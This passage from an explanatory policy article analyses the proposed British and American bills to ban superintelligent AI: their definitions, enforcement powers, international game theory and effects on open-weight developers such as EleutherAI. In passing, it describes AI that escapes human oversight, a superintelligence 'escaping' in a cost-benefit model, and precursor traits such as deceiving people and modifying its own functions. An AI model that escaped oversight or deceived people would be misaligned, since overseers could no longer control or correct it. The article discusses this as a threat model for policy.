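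Neither bill is likely to become law. The British government opposed Sobel's from the start, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. The government kept to this position after the letter to Burnham, described in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

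Bills from MPs outside the government rarely pass without its support. MPs were due to debate Sobel's bill on 13 November, but they probably did not discuss it in any depth, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described the first such debate as still to come. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, also wants Britain to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. Ministers have not settled on an alternative. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, they were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

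Pinsent Masons thought the bill conflicted with the agenda of President Trump and the Republican majority in Congress. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the British draft would forbid

ControlAI's draft is the more detailed of the two, and it would turn much of *A Narrow Path* into law. It would restrict three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. The first is resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and for what purpose, as far as the supplier knows. Any supplier who suspected a crime would have to report it.

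The draft also restricts four skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- acquiring enough money to buy staff or infrastructure
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Under the draft, a skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving any such skill, meaning by enough that an expert would consider the increase meaningful. As one precaution, they would be legally required to filter training data, a method EleutherAI developed to make open models safer.

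Finally, the draft makes it a crime to automate AI research. An AI may help with experiments, but people have to specify or approve its objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. Kyle O'Brien's use of AI agents to run his experiments around the clock would probably be legal if he approved the plans. If he set out to build agents that chose and designed the experiments themselves, he could face life in prison, even for safety research, which the draft does not exempt.

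Suppose a company trains a better general-purpose model in London. It wants the model to write software, but the model also becomes much better at hacking, a forbidden skill. A court would presume that the company had created a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, even though it had not improved that skill deliberately. To convict the company of recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that it ignored the risk or that a reasonable developer would have stopped. Breaking the rules on precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the breach was connected with that risk.

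The draft would therefore affect ordinary frontier training long before anyone built a superintelligence. It also contains drafting errors. The section on penalties for automating research refers to a subsection that does not exist, and the fine for ignoring precautions is attached to the wrong subsection. Both errors would be easy for lawyers to fix, but they matter because the draft allows life sentences.

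### Whether anyone can define superintelligence

The campaign's supporters have defined superintelligence in several ways in quick succession. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined it as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The later British draft defines it by whether a system can defeat the state, and the American bill by comparison with human abilities. Trump has made the word even less precise. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he plans to call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

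A definition based on human abilities is easier to test, but it may already cover some existing systems, because the best models can match people at a broad range of tasks. The American bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

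Casar replied to worries about the bill's reach that it would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is reassuring about narrow systems but not about general-purpose ones. Sanders answered more directly that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On that view, the bill is supposed to affect today's companies. That position is coherent, but it requires a case against present frontier AI as well as future superintelligence.

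The British draft handles the overlap better because it mostly targets improvements. A model that can already hack would not automatically be illegal, but making it materially better at hacking could be. This gives regulators something they can measure. But general intelligence helps with hacking, making money and persuading people, so the line between a better assistant and a more dangerous one would often depend on an expert's judgement. Most of the argument would be about what counts as a material improvement rather than how to define superintelligence.

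### Whether a ban could be enforced

ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary, the minister responsible for policing, order a company to stop an activity or preserve evidence. Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test an AI themselves. They could keep their test questions secret so that the company could not train the model to pass them. The draft also protects whistleblowers and allows more lenient treatment of people who report accidents.

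These powers would work best against large companies, which need enormous numbers of chips and employ many people who might report violations. They would work less well if better methods let smaller groups do the same work with fewer chips. As the campaigners emphasise, tests cannot prove that an ability is absent, so it would be easier for inspectors to show that a company had broken the law than for the company to show that it had complied.

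British law also cannot stop much of what worries ControlAI. ControlAI's draft covers only activities substantially in the United Kingdom. Under it, an American company that trained a superintelligence in Texas without British involvement would commit no offence. London-based Google DeepMind might be covered even if it used computers abroad, provided that a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happened in Britain, but it could respond by moving that work.

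For this reason, the British bill makes most sense as a first step towards a treaty, which the government would have a legal duty to seek. The draft requires ministers to arrange international meetings at least twice a year and to report their progress to Parliament. The American bill would have a much more direct effect because most of the leading companies are American.

### Whether rival countries would go along

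Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He said America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and repeated his opposition to international control of AI. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry also opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Whether a country would want to defect depends mostly on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Suppose that it would gain *G* by building a superintelligence it could control, and lose *L* if the superintelligence escaped. Let *c* be the probability of escape. If everyone else holds back, building it is worthwhile only if

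(1 − *c*)*G* > *cL*,

or *c* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be ten times as large as the gain, the country should build only if it thinks the chance of escape is below about 9%. Leahy thinks it is far higher, so in his view no well-informed government would want to defect. Trump talks about superintelligence as a prize, which makes sense only if *c* is low.

If a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, a country faces much of the danger whatever it does, and holding back mainly means giving up the chance to win. Two governments could both prefer that nobody built superintelligence and still race because neither trusted the other. A treaty would need inspections good enough to assure each that the other was complying. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and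 safety standards.

Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry about China. A better reply to that worry is that if America really leads by a lot, as Trump claims, it has time to pause and try to negotiate. It is uncertain how long America could wait, and the pause in the American bill lasts until the new department has written its rules, with no fixed end date.

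Some groups that fear superintelligence want a different approach. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for something "more measured". He had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal to end the competition.

### Who would hold the power

Belrose objected that a body able to enforce a worldwide pause could become a tyranny. The British draft gives her some reason for concern. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and renew the order repeatedly. The home secretary could also extend the list of dangerous skills, although Parliament would have to approve each addition.

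The draft does limit the minister's power, requiring the minister to give reasons, consider milder measures and explain each renewal to Parliament. More importantly, the ban also applies to the government, so ministers could not build a superintelligence for the army after stopping companies from building one. Belrose could reply that a worldwide treaty would still need an enforcer, and that no parliament would supervise that enforcer as closely as the British Parliament supervises the home secretary.

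Her objection has more force against the later phases of *A Narrow Path*. Someone would eventually have to do the research on powerful AI under human control, and a joint laboratory allowed to do what no one else may do would be extremely powerful. But without a ban, power also concentrates in the few companies that both Leahy and Biderman distrust. The campaigners can fairly say that forbidding everyone to build a superintelligence distributes power more evenly than a race with one winner.

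### What a ban would mean for open models

Neither bill is intended to ban open weights, and EleutherAI has released nothing close to a superintelligence. The British draft requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk, which should protect small models. But it would still apply to volunteers. It treats an unincorporated association as a "person", so a group like the original EleutherAI, which had no legal existence, could commit an offence. The group could be fined up to £18 million however little money it had, and members who took part could be liable individually.

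The American definition may be stricter for open models than for closed ones, because it includes any system that people could "easily" modify to reach human abilities across many tasks. A regulator would therefore have to judge an open model by what the most skilled user might turn it into, perhaps with tools made after its release. EleutherAI's own research gives the regulator some reason to be strict, since O'Brien now says filtering is not enough for a model that anyone can change.

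The American bill would also require developers to get federal approval before deploying a system publicly. The regulator could approve a private model provisionally, but would have to make a final decision on open weights on the first day. That would encourage caution, so developers might publish only weaker models or none. As with SB 1047, EleutherAI could then lose access to other developers' models even if its own remained legal.

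A ban would also do little about models that people had already downloaded. Under the British draft, a court that convicted a developer would have to order the relevant weights destroyed, including copies and modified versions. It could enforce that order on the developer's machines, but not on copies held by thousands of people abroad.
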